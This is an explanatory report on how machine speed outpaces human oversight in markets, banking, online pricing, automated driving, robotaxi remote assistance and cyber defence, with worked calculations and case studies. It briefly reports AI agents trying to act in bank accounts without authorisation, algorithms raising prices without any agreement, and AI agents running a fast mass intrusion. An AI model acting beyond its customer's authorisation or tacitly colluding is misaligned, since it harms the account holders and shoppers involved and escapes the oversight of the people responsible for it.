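Kohli's wealth-management model points to a different cause of trouble. Each simulated client has an agent that divides savings between cash and 20 large US shares, with price movements drawn from 1990 to 2022. Half of the agents sell when volatility rises above a target, and 30 per cent halve their holdings once the client has lost 15 per cent. Either rule sensibly protects one client, but together they make many agents sell into a falling market, as the chains of stop orders did in 2010.

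Kohli measures how far the agents' own trading pushes the market down in the worst 1 per cent of five-day periods. The fall is 0.62 per cent if agents manage 1 per cent of the market, 1.41 per cent if they manage 5 per cent and 2.16 per cent if they manage 15 per cent. These falls are 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by an older type of automated adviser, which holds the same opinions but reviews each client once a month on staggered dates. At a 5 per cent share the ratio is 1.82, give or take 0.79, so the true difference could be small.

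Unlike Ross and colleagues, Kohli finds that the similarity of the models hardly matters for a market-wide fall. Agents with the same opinion mostly move money from one share to another. They crowd into particular shares but sell little of the market as a whole, whereas the protective rules sell everything. Replacing today's dominant provider with ten equal ones left the worst falls almost unchanged, but it did help when a single provider's model went wrong. Feeding bad information to a provider with 80 per cent of the agents cut prices by 1.05 per cent, compared with 0.19 per cent when the provider was one of ten equal ones.

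An obvious remedy is to sell more slowly. If an agent's sale would lower the price by 5 per cent in one day, spreading it over five days would lower the price by 1 per cent a day. Measures of volatility add up squared daily moves, so the sale would contribute 5 instead of 25. In theory, the slower sale should therefore affect rules based on volatility only a fifth as much, but it would still trigger rules based on losses because the client would still lose 5 per cent by the end.

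The full simulation gave nearly the opposite result. The volatility rules responded mainly to turbulence that the agents had not caused, which slower selling cannot reduce. Slower selling helped more under the loss rules, because new buyers arrived between one day's sales and the next, which reduced the total loss.

| Remedy in Kohli's model | Change in the worst falls | If all agents use the volatility rule | If all agents use the loss rule |
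|---|---|---|---|
| Spread sales over five days | −24% | −19% | −34% |
| Give clients' rules different settings | −52% | −65% | −8%, possibly zero |
| Participation breaker | −35% | not tested | not tested |
| All three together | −63% | not tested | not tested |

The participation breaker is a circuit breaker that applies only to the agents. Once their combined orders pass 20 per cent of the usual daily volume, they may trade no more than 10 per cent that day. On its own, this version intervened on about 15 per cent of days. A stricter version cut the worst falls by 59 per cent but intervened on more than half of all days, which made it more like a permanent restriction than an emergency measure. Combined with the other two remedies, the breaker intervened on fewer than 1 per cent of days.

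No single firm can see the agents' combined orders, so the firms would have to pool their totals. Kohli proposes adding random noise to the totals so that nobody can work out one client's trades. With ten million clients the noise made no difference. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, it triggered the breaker on enough ordinary days to raise the share of days with a halt by 23 percentage points.

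The model has large gaps. Its agents follow rules and are not language models. It advances one day at a time, so it cannot represent a crash that lasts minutes. Other traders in the model don't anticipate the agents' sales, although when a fund must sell for five days in a row, others could easily profit by selling on the first day. The effect also depends heavily on the episode. In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents with a tenth of the market deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points. In a replay of 2008, they made the fall slightly smaller because they had sold early and bought back before the market reached its lowest point.

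The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and the German Bundesbank are preparing to put language models in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. Their *Project Logos* (2026) will compare the models with managers that follow fixed rules, to find out what makes their decisions more or less alike. BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026, and its page had no results in late August.

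### A bank run within minutes

Banks promise to repay deposits on demand but keep only part of the money as cash. If too many customers withdraw at once, a bank has to borrow or sell assets quickly, and it may fail even if its assets would eventually have been worth enough to repay everyone.

On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew about $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in California, roughly a quarter of its deposits. The bank expected to lose another $100 billion the next day, but regulators closed it on the morning of 10 March. No AI agents were involved. Many depositors were start-ups that knew one another, had far more in the bank than deposit insurance covered, and could move it by phone. Stanford (2026), reporting on a policy forum, quotes the view that the panic's speed was "multiples of anything that anyone had seen before".

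In a scenario described by Federal Reserve Governor Barr, AI agents that watch interest rates and signs of trouble could move deposits without a frightened customer having to call the bank. If many agents did so together, a run could develop within minutes, according to the summary of his speech in Bot Mutiny's *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs* (2026). Professor Simon Johnson told US lawmakers that it would take "seconds, not minutes", according to Citizen Portal's *Lawmakers and experts warn agentic AI could accelerate bank runs*.

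What matters to the bank is how long its cash lasts compared with how long it needs to raise more:

time until the cash runs out = cash ÷ outflow per hour

A hypothetical bank has $200 billion of deposits and $20 billion of cash, and needs four hours to borrow against its bonds. If a quarter of the deposits leave over ten hours, as at Silicon Valley Bank, the outflow is $5 billion an hour. The cash lasts four hours, so the loan arrives just in time. If AI agents control 15 per cent of the deposits, or $30 billion, and move all of it within ten minutes, the cash runs out after 6 minutes and 40 seconds, nearly four hours before the loan arrives.

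If the agents controlled only 10 per cent of the deposits, they could withdraw at most $20 billion, and the bank could pay it all however fast they acted. Beyond a certain point, the share of deposits under automatic control matters more than the agents' speed. The bank can also prepare by pledging its bonds to the central bank beforehand so that it can borrow within minutes, whereas a faster treasurer would help very little.

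This is a reaction gap for the bank and its supervisors, and a priority gap for its customers. Banks repay depositors in the order their requests arrive. In the example, customers with agents collect the whole $20 billion, while someone who hears the news an hour later has to wait for the loan or for the deposit insurer. In the United States, insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so firms and wealthy savers without an agent are most at risk.

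Barr proposed three safeguards, which the Chinese financial site 金融界's *美联储理事Barr称AI智能体或加大未来银行挤兑风险* (2026) lists:

- Banks should verify that the customer has explicitly agreed to the specific action.
- Technical controls should limit what an agent can do.
- Both rules and values should constrain its behaviour.

Requiring customers to approve their agents' transfers would slow a run considerably. If a third of the customers in the example approve within four hours, $10 billion leaves instead of $30 billion. But this delay depends on people being too busy or indifferent to respond, and a message that reads "Your agent wants to move all your money out of this bank" may prompt them to act. Customers can also learn to tap "yes" without reading, as Citigroup's trader did with 711 warnings.

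The second safeguard is a limit set in advance, which doesn't require anyone to be watching. For instance, if each agent could withdraw at most $5,000 an hour, emptying a $50,000 account would take ten hours. But agents that know about the cap have a reason to start withdrawing earlier, a weakness similar to the magnet effect of market halts. The third safeguard is hard to assess without knowing which values Barr has in mind. An agent loyal to its customer should move money out of a shaky bank quickly, while one that considers the banking system should perhaps leave it there.

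How soon any of this could happen is in dispute. *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) points to technical hurdles and depositors' inertia. Most households have less in the bank than deposit insurance covers, so they have little reason to withdraw it in a panic. But agents may also move money to earn more interest. On a balance of $50,000, an extra 3.5 percentage points of interest is worth $1,750 a year. Many people never get round to switching accounts to collect it, and banks rely on that. An agent would switch, and a bank that lost its low-interest deposits all at once would be short of cash, just as it would be after a panic.

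Barr reported that major banks had found some AI agents trying to act in retail accounts without authorisation that the banks could verify. Bot Mutiny notes that Barr gave no count of the affected accounts and described no actual bank run.

### The first offer to reach a shopping agent

When AI agents shop, an honest seller with a better product may lose to one that replies faster. Microsoft researchers found this in 2025 with Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which customers' agents look for services such as restaurant meals or home repairs and negotiate with agents that represent businesses. All the models they tested as buyers strongly favoured the first offer they received. The researchers estimated that replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality.

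Suppose one plumber's agent quotes $200 after one second, and another's quotes $150 after three seconds. If the buyer's agent accepts the first reasonable offer, its owner pays $50 more than necessary. The plumbers soon learn that replying faster wins more work than charging less, so they spend money on faster agents, just as trading firms spend money on microwave links.

The cause is different, though, because the rules of a continuous exchange reward speed, whereas the buyers' agents in Magentic Marketplace were free to wait but did not. Telling the agents to collect offers for 30 seconds and then compare them would turn each purchase into a small batch auction. By the δ/T rule from the previous section, a two-second lead would then matter for about 7 per cent of offers, those whose slower rival misses the deadline. A 30-second wait makes no difference to a person who needs a plumber. The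 agents used 2025 models, and newer ones may be more likely to wait, but that would need a new test.

### Shops that reprice at different speeds

Speed can also raise prices even when every shopper has time to compare. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay studied online retailers of allergy medicines. Some could change prices every hour, others only once a day or week. The fast retailers charged less than the slow ones for the same products, but Brown and MacKay argue that the difference in speed raises prices at both groups.

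A retailer that sets its price once a week knows that if it cuts its price to win customers, a rival with hourly pricing will follow almost at once and take most of them back. The slower retailer therefore has little reason to cut its price and keeps it high. The rival then only has to price slightly below it.

An example with simple numbers makes the effect visible. Suppose each of two shops sells

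168 − 2 × (its own price) + (the other shop's price)

packets a week, and ignore their costs. If both set prices at the same moment, without knowing the other's choice, each does best at $56. If one shop has to commit for the week and the other responds, the fast shop's best answer to a price P is (168 + P)/4. The slow shop can work this out, and with that answer in mind its own best price is $60. The fast shop then charges $57.

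| | Both set prices at once | Slow shop | Fast shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $56 | $60 | $57 |
| Packets sold | 112 | 105 | 114 |
| Weekly takings | $6,272 | $6,300 | $6,498 |

Both shops earn more, and the fast one gains about eight times as much as the slow one. Shoppers pay for all of these gains. The shops have not agreed on anything or even exchanged a message, so laws against price-fixing offer little help.

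The fast shop benefits because it can always move last. This is an unusual priority gap because the slow shop doesn't lose. Slowing everyone down equally would not fix it, but a common schedule would. If both shops could change prices only at midnight, without seeing each other's new price, the price in the example would return to $56. The risk is that regular, visible price changes also make it easier for shops to coordinate on purpose. Cheap AI tools might also shrink the gap by letting small shops reprice as often as large ones. But if two programs respond to each other all day, a price cut again brings in customers for only a few minutes, so equal speed alone doesn't guarantee low prices.

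### Halts and kill switches for AI traders

In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). But in a speech in November 2026, he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The full committee also examined what might happen when many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

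In June, Breeden had suggested exploring two remedies. One is a guardrail, such as a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The other is to include public aims in the objectives that agents pursue. Breeden considers it unrealistic to have a person approve every action an agent takes, which leaves limits that don't depend on human approval.

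A market-wide halt for faulty AI would work much like exchanges' existing halts, and would also act only after prices had moved. A switch that stopped only AI agents would be more precise, but someone would have to know which orders came from agents and which model produced each one. The EU's order-tracing rules for trading firms fall far short of what would be needed to trace a million savers' orders to one faulty model. Such a switch could also do harm. If 40 per cent of agents run on the faulty model, stopping them removes their purchases as well as their sales, just as trading firms' own pauses removed buyers in May 2010.

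Building public aims into agents' objectives would act earlier, before anyone sells. An agent might, for example, accept a slightly worse result for its client to avoid selling into a panic. The client would have to agree, but would have good reason to refuse, because one saver's restraint does nothing for the market and loses money if other savers' agents sell first. Ross and colleagues describe the same difficulty with the choice of model, where each firm prefers the most capable one although the market might be safer with more variety. A public aim would therefore have to bind all agents, which makes it a regulation whose details somebody must specify and check. Kohli's remedy of varied settings is easier to defend to a client, who keeps a protective rule but has a different threshold from other savers.

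Of the three dangers Hall lists, only volatility is a natural target for a halt, because it can trigger one. Agents that collude may keep prices steady but too high, which would not trip a switch that responds to sudden price moves. When liquidity disappears, agents have stopped offering to trade, and a kill switch cannot make them start again. Regulators could require the agents' owners to keep quoting prices, but dealers in 2010 met such a duty with one-cent stub quotes.

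## Automated cars among human drivers

An automatic halt is riskier on a road than in a market, because a car that stops in a traffic lane becomes an obstacle for everyone behind it, while an exchange can stop trading for five minutes without directly hurting anyone. The speed gap between humans and machines is also much smaller on the road than in a market. An automated car may respond to the car ahead within a few tenths of a second, while an attentive driver needs about a second.

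That difference matters when automated cars and human drivers follow one another, when an automated car hands control back to the person in the driver's seat, and when a driverless taxi sends a question to office staff because its software has low confidence about what to do. The first two situations can produce reaction gaps, and the third produced a review gap in San Francisco in December 2025.

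### How a tap of the brakes becomes a jam

Suppose a line of cars is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour and the first driver briefly slows to 45. The second driver notices about a second later, when the gap has shrunk, and has to slow to perhaps 43 to reopen it. The third driver sees a bigger slowdown and brakes harder still, and far enough back, the cars come to a stop.

A line of cars is string stable if a disturbance does not grow as it passes from one car to the next. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers cars that keep their lane without the driver's help, requires manufacturers to address string instability, which it defines as a following car amplifying a disturbance in the speed of the car in front.

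One of the oldest models of car-following shows where the limit lies. Each driver responds to the difference in speed as it was τ seconds ago:

acceleration = λ × (speed of the car in front − own speed), both measured τ seconds earlier

Here λ is how strongly the driver responds. If the car in front speeds up and slows down regularly at a frequency ω, the follower's swings are larger than the leader's by a factor of

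λ / √(λ² + ω² − 2λω·sin(ωτ))

This factor is above 1 whenever ω is less than 2λ·sin(ωτ). For slow swings, sin(ωτ) is nearly ωτ, so the line amplifies them if λτ is greater than 0.5. If λτ is 0.5 or less, swings don't grow at any frequency.

In the delay model, a single driver following a steady car remains stable up to a λτ of 1.57. Drivers with a λτ between 0.5 and 1.57 can therefore each follow well and still create a jam together. With a delay τ of one second and a λ of 0.6 per second, a swing in speed that repeats every nine seconds grows by about 8 per cent at each car. After 20 cars it is 4.6 times as large, so a variation of 2 kilometres an hour at the front grows to more than 9.

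A car with the same λ and a delay of 0.2 seconds has a λτ of 0.12 and damps the swing instead. But a car with quick sensors can still amplify the swing, because its stability also depends on how its maker has tuned it. Researchers who tested seven cars with commercial adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, reported in 2020 that all seven amplified disturbances.

### One steady car on a ring

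In 2008 Japanese physicists published an experiment in which 22 cars drove around a circular track. The cars started evenly spaced and at the same speed, and the track had no junctions or narrow sections to slow them. But a jam formed and travelled backwards around the ring at about the speed of jams on real motorways.

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated the experiment in Arizona with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre ring, and tested a way to stop the waves by controlling the speed of only one car. In the first run, a wave appeared after 79 seconds. About 45 seconds later, they switched on a controller that held that car at a steady speed and slowed it only when it got too close to the car in front.

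The best steady speed was 7.5 metres a second, almost exactly the traffic's average speed. At that setting, the controlled car and the cars behind it hardly ever had to brake. When the team raised the setting to 8 metres a second, the car kept catching up with the one ahead, and the wave came back. It also came back when a person took over the speed control again.

| Change from the first wave to the best period under control | Automatic control, speed set by an observer | Trained driver, speed set by an observer | Automatic control that works out the average speed itself |
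|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in speed | −80.8% | −49.5% | −54.7% |
| Hard braking per kilometre | −98.6% | −76.2% | −74.4% |
| Fuel used | −42.5% | −22.1% | −28.1% |
| Cars passing per hour | +14.1% | +9.8% | −2.5% |

The trained driver's result is the most informative about differences in reaction speed, because a person with ordinary reflexes removed half of the variation in speed by holding a steady speed instead of chasing the car in front. The automatic system wasn't especially quick either. It took about 1.6 seconds to respond to a command to go one metre a second faster, and 0.8 seconds to respond to a command to slow down. The benefit came mainly from knowing the average speed and leaving enough room to ignore brief changes.

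These figures probably overstate the method's benefit, since they compare the first wave with the best period of control. Stern and colleagues had also told the other drivers to catch up whenever a gap opened, so that they would not smooth the traffic themselves. Nobody could overtake in the experiment, whereas on a real motorway other drivers can move into the space that a steady car leaves in front of it.

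In November 2022, a team tested the idea with 100 equipped cars on a busy four-lane stretch of Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary et al., 2023) reports on one of these cars, which drove in a single lane and followed its own smoothing rule while roadside equipment tracked every vehicle around it. Speeds behind the car fluctuated less and differed less from one vehicle to the next. The result is encouraging because the surrounding drivers were ordinary commuters who had received no instructions. But it is weaker evidence than the ring experiments, because the researchers could not switch the controller off and watch the same traffic form a wave again.

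Smoother automated driving is the cheapest of the remedies for roads, because it needs only a software change and seems to work when fewer than one car in 20 has it. But most of the benefit goes to the people in the cars behind. Other drivers cut in front of the smooth car, so its owner may prefer a setting that follows more closely. Regulation 157 deals with part of this problem by requiring an automated car to restore its following distance after another car cuts in, without braking harshly unless there is an emergency.

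### Struck from behind

Human drivers often run into the back of automated cars. Of the first 26 crashes that companies reported to California, from 2014 to early 2017, about six in ten were rear-end collisions. That seems to suggest that automated cars brake in ways that people do not expect.

The share of crashes that are rear-end hits can't by itself show whether automated cars are more likely to be hit from behind. For example, human-driven and automated cars might each be hit from behind 10 times over the same distance, while the human-driven cars have 30 other crashes and the automated cars have 5. Rear-end hits would then make up 25 per cent of crashes for human-driven cars and 67 per cent for automated ones, although the risk of being hit from behind is the same. A fair comparison needs the number of rear-end hits per mile on similar roads and a record of how hard the car in front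 was braking.

A calculation shows how abrupt braking and inattention interact. Two cars travel at 50 kilometres an hour, and the one behind can brake at 7 metres per second squared, close to the maximum on a dry road. If the car in front brakes more gently, at a rate b, the gap needed to avoid a collision is

gap = τ² × 7b / (2 × (7 − b))

If both brake equally hard, the gap has to be the full distance that the second car covers during its driver's delay.

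| Gap needed at 50 km/h | Driver behind reacts in 1.5 seconds | Driver behind reacts in 2.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Car in front brakes gently (3 m/s²) | 6 metres | 16 metres |
| Car in front brakes fully (7 m/s²) | 21 metres | 35 metres |

An attentive driver 12 metres behind avoids a car that brakes gently but hits one that brakes fully, while an inattentive driver hits both. An automated car can therefore prevent some of these crashes by braking earlier and less sharply, even when the law would blame the driver behind.

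Some collisions have followed braking that was probably unnecessary. In 2024 the US road safety regulator opened an investigation after test cars from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, braked suddenly and two motorcyclists ran into them. Zoox later recalled the software. Regulation 157 treats any braking above 5 metres per second squared as an emergency manoeuvre, which it allows only when a collision is imminent and gentler braking could not prevent it.

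An automated car designed never to brake for false alarms will sometimes brake too late for a real hazard. Uber's test cars had a built-in delay to reduce false alarms, and this delay contributed to the first death of a pedestrian struck by an automated car.

### A one-second delay in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data:

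| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The car's radar detected Herzberg |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time |
| 1.2 seconds | It recognised that a collision was likely, and the built-in delay began |
| 0.2 seconds | The delay ended, the car sounded a warning and began to slow down |
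| 0.02 seconds | The operator took hold of the steering wheel |

Uber had programmed the car to wait one second after detecting an emergency. During that second, the software could check whether the danger was real, and the operator could step in. But the operator had been looking down at a phone streaming a television programme, and looked up only about a second before the impact.

The car was travelling at about 43 miles an hour when the delay began, and hit Herzberg at 39. Full braking at the start of the delay would not have prevented the collision, but it would have cut the impact speed to less than 20 miles an hour, assuming a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared. Braking only about a fifth of a second earlier would have stopped the car in time. The software had detected Herzberg more than four seconds before the delay began, so the larger failure was that it could not predict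 her path.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A few months earlier, Uber had made inattention more likely by reducing the crew of its test cars from two people to one. An operator who watches a car drive correctly for hours has little to do and is strongly tempted to look elsewhere.

In this case, Uber's engineers added a one-second delay to slow the car to human pace. Such a delay can help only if the person uses the extra time. Uber later removed the delay. It could also have let the car brake moderately during that second, which would have made a false alarm less disruptive and a real collision less deadly.

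### Ten seconds to take over

Cars now on sale require less of the driver, at least in principle. Under Regulation 157, a driver using a lane-keeping system may look away from the road, and the car must give notice before it returns control.

How much notice people need depends on what they are doing. Bo Zhang and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, with averages in individual experiments ranging from less than one second to almost 20. People took over later when they were holding a phone or tablet. They took over sooner when the situation was urgent, which fits the earlier non-urgent test, in which drivers typically took about five or six seconds.

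Regulation 157 allows for far more than the average. The handover works like this:

1. When the car detects a situation it cannot handle, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it gives the driver a visual signal together with a sound or a vibration. It also switches off any film or game on its own screens.
2. The car continues to drive. It may slow down but should not stop unless it has to.
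3. After four seconds at the latest, the warning gets stronger and includes a vibration or a similar physical signal.
4. If the driver has not responded after ten seconds, the car may begin to stop by itself, with its hazard lights on. It should slow down by no more than 4 metres per second squared.

The first version of the regulation allowed speeds of up to 60 kilometres an hour, and the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130. The table assumes the car does not slow down during the ten seconds.

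| | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in an average takeover (2.7 seconds) | 45 metres | 98 metres |
| Distance in the ten-second transition | 167 metres | 361 metres |
| Distance to stop afterwards at 4 m/s² | 35 metres | 163 metres |
| Transition and stop together | About 200 metres | About 525 metres |
| Total time | 14 seconds | 19 seconds |

The slowest driver in the non-urgent test took almost 26 seconds, by which time the car would have stopped from either speed. No realistic notice period would cover everyone. At 130 kilometres an hour, a car travels almost a kilometre in 26 seconds.

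The regulation therefore does not depend on the driver in an emergency. If an obstacle suddenly appears, the car has to brake or swerve by itself, even during a handover. For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the car must warn the driver early enough that it can still stop before getting there. For an unexpected event, it warns the driver as soon as it detects the problem, which may leave less than ten seconds. The car is also allowed to begin stopping immediately if it has a serious fault.

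The car also monitors the driver before any handover begins. At least two signs, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, must have confirmed within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. Otherwise, the car gives a warning and, within 15 seconds, asks the driver to take over. This check would soon detect a driver who had fallen asleep, but it might miss one absorbed in a phone, because people still blink and move their heads while watching a film.

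A speed cap makes these hazards easier to manage. Raising the speed from 60 to 130 km/h multiplies the distance covered in ten seconds by 2.2 and the stopping distance by 4.7. But a car limited to 60 km/h on a clear motorway would be a hazard to faster traffic behind it. RDW's *ALKS*, a guide from the Dutch vehicle authority, describes the first version as mainly an assistant for traffic jams, where other cars are slow too.

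An automated car that stops in its lane is a nuisance in a traffic jam, but may cause a pile-up on a fast motorway. Regulation 157 therefore permits speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during its automatic stop, for example to reach the hard shoulder. I think this condition is more valuable than the speed cap, because it makes the driver's response less important at any speed.

 

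In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). A driverless car has nobody on board to take over, so any human help has to come from outside the car.

### More questions than staff could answer

Waymo is the largest US operator of driverless taxis. When a car's software needs help, it sends a question to a remote worker, who gives advice but does not drive the car. The software can accept or reject the advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 of these workers were on duty worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about one worker for every 43 cars, which is enough as long as the cars need help at different times.

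On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went out. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a spike in these requests, which led to a backlog, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

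SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes the consequences more fully, based on a public hearing in March 2026. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars obstructed emergency services. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and stalled cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The same surge in requests delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, so the people trying to move the cars had to wait too.

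A hypothetical example shows how quickly this can happen. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 workers can give 140 answers a minute. On a normal day, 3,000 cars each ask one question an hour, or 50 a minute in total, so the workers are busy about a third of the time. If 1,000 of those cars are in a city without traffic lights and each asks a question every four minutes, the total rises to 283 a minute and the backlog grows by 143 a minute. After ten minutes, about 1,430 questions are waiting, and a new one takes about ten minutes to reach a person.

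The example leaves out a feedback loop in which a car waiting in an intersection blocks other cars, whose software may then ask for help too. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case.

Public debate has paid more attention to connection delay than to the time cars spend queuing for remote help. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, based on letters from seven companies, lists average one-way delays of roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds and warns that outdated information could lead to bad advice. Waymo's figures are 150 milliseconds for its US staff and 250 for those abroad. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds, which would matter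 if somebody were steering it remotely. A stopped car that needs advice is held up far longer by a ten-minute queue, which is 2,400 times as long as that delay.

All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their cars ask for help. Without that number, a city cannot calculate how many cars a given number of staff can support in an emergency. At the San Francisco hearing, Waymo also declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond.

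### Fewer questions, more staff or a better place to stop

Waymo responded mainly by reducing the number of questions. It had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small. After the power cut, it began giving all its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections with less hesitation. It also told the hearing that it had trained its hotline staff further and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first.

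In the example, cutting the questions from the affected city by 60 per cent would reduce the total to 133 a minute, which the existing 70 workers could handle. Without that cut, the company would need 142 people on duty at all times, and on a normal day they would be busy for less than a fifth of their shift. More staff would help with small disturbances, but a company can hardly keep enough people waiting for an event that affects a whole city at once.

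The drawback of requesting human confirmation less often is that the software makes more decisions alone. But human confirmation doesn't guarantee safety. In one case described by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, a remote worker gave a Waymo car incorrect information, and the car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. Whether fewer requests make the cars safer depends on how well the software handles the situations in which it no longer requests confirmation.

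Later events in 2026 give reason for doubt. During the power cut, police officers directed traffic by hand at some intersections, so a car that crosses dark intersections more decisively must also recognise an officer and follow hand signals. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November because of problems with closed freeway lanes and with intersections under manual control. The recall consisted of a software update.

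California barred Waymo's cars from freeways on 11 November. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three of them had driven into an active construction zone on Highway 101. Separately, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Highway 280. The construction-zone incident caused no collisions or injuries, but the state cited repeated incursions despite earlier corrections. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that the California ban was the second freeway halt in the state that year.

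These failures came from wrong decisions by the software. Faster staff might not have prevented them, because a car alerts staff only when its software detects a problem. The ban worked as a kill switch for one type of road. It was effective because the cars could still use other streets, but it came only after several incidents.

A car that can stop safely on its own avoids the queue for remote help. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told Markey that Aurora's driverless trucks must remain safe if no remote worker responds, for instance by pulling off the freeway. That rule is sound where there is a hard shoulder, but in a city the nearest place to stop may be the middle of an intersection, and a stop that protects the passengers can hold up an ambulance. Cars can also stop for reasons unrelated to unanswered questions. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled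 and caught fire on July 4*, reports that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco on the Fourth of July.

A city therefore needs a stricter definition of a safe stop, one that requires the car to first clear the intersection and any route that emergency vehicles need. The operator also has to stop sending cars into the affected area. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called the December stoppage an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software had failed. Waymo eventually suspended its service, had its cars pull over and returned them to their depots in waves, but people had to make that decision while the backlog was growing.

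A circuit breaker based on the length of the queue could act sooner. About a minute after the lights go out in the example, the wait for an answer exceeds one minute. If a wait that long automatically stopped new trips into the area, the cars already there would still need help, but no others would join them.

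## Automated cyber defence and faulty updates

A company with an intruder in its network cannot stop and wait for advice as a Waymo car can, because the intruder may reach other machines before anyone has read the first alert. Security programs therefore often act without asking a human. These programs also receive updates at machine speed, and in July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

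### How fast attackers move

Attackers often need only hours to exploit a newly published flaw. *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's finding that attackers exploited 91 per cent of flaws within 48 hours when demonstration code was public. The fastest attack began after 35 minutes.

Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, measures the average time from the release of a patch for a software flaw to the flaw's first use in an attack. This was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, puts it at about minus seven days for 2025, so first attacks came on average a week before the patch. A few extreme cases can produce such an average. If attackers use one flaw 100 days before its patch and nine others three days after theirs, the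 mean is also about minus seven days, although prompt patching would have helped in nine of the ten cases.

Once inside a network, intruders took an average of 29 minutes to spread in 2025, and 27 seconds in the fastest case, according to CrowdStrike (2026). Mandiant found that the median time before one criminal group handed its access to another had dropped from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so the 22 seconds measure the handover, not the time until serious damage. The median intruder in Mandiant's data went unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11 the year before, so in many cases people had plenty of time to respond but did not know they needed to.

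Both companies sell protection against such attacks, so they benefit from alarming figures. However, Mandiant attributed most of the breaches of 2025 to human and organisational failures and did not blame AI.

*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), a newsletter from the investment firm a16z, describes an August 2026 attack in which one person directed a few hundred AI agents at a print-management program used mainly by schools and offices. The agents prepared the attack and broke into their first victim in under four hours. The next morning, they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds, and the total eventually reached 395. Nobody could have stopped the attack by hand in those 26 seconds, but the program's flaws had been public for four days before the agents started work. An organisation that had fixed or disconnected its server in those four days would have been safe.

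Few organisations are that quick. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are already known to use.

### What a false alarm costs

In automated defence, a program on each machine looks for attacks by comparing current activity with known signs of an attack and with the machine's normal behaviour. It can then alert a person or respond by itself.

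| Response | Cost of a false alarm | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert a person | A few minutes of an analyst's time | Close the alert |
| Isolate a machine from the network | One employee cannot work, or many if the machine is a shared server | Usually one command from the security team |
| Block an account | One person is locked out, or a service stops if a program uses the account | Restore access after checking who the user is |
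| Install a patch | A program or the whole machine may stop working | Remove the patch, or repair the machine by hand if it no longer starts |

Even a good detector can produce far more false alarms than real ones, because intrusions are rare. Suppose a company checks 10,000 machines every hour, and one check in 100,000 gives a false alarm. That makes 2.4 false alarms a day, or 120 for each real intrusion if one happens every 50 days.

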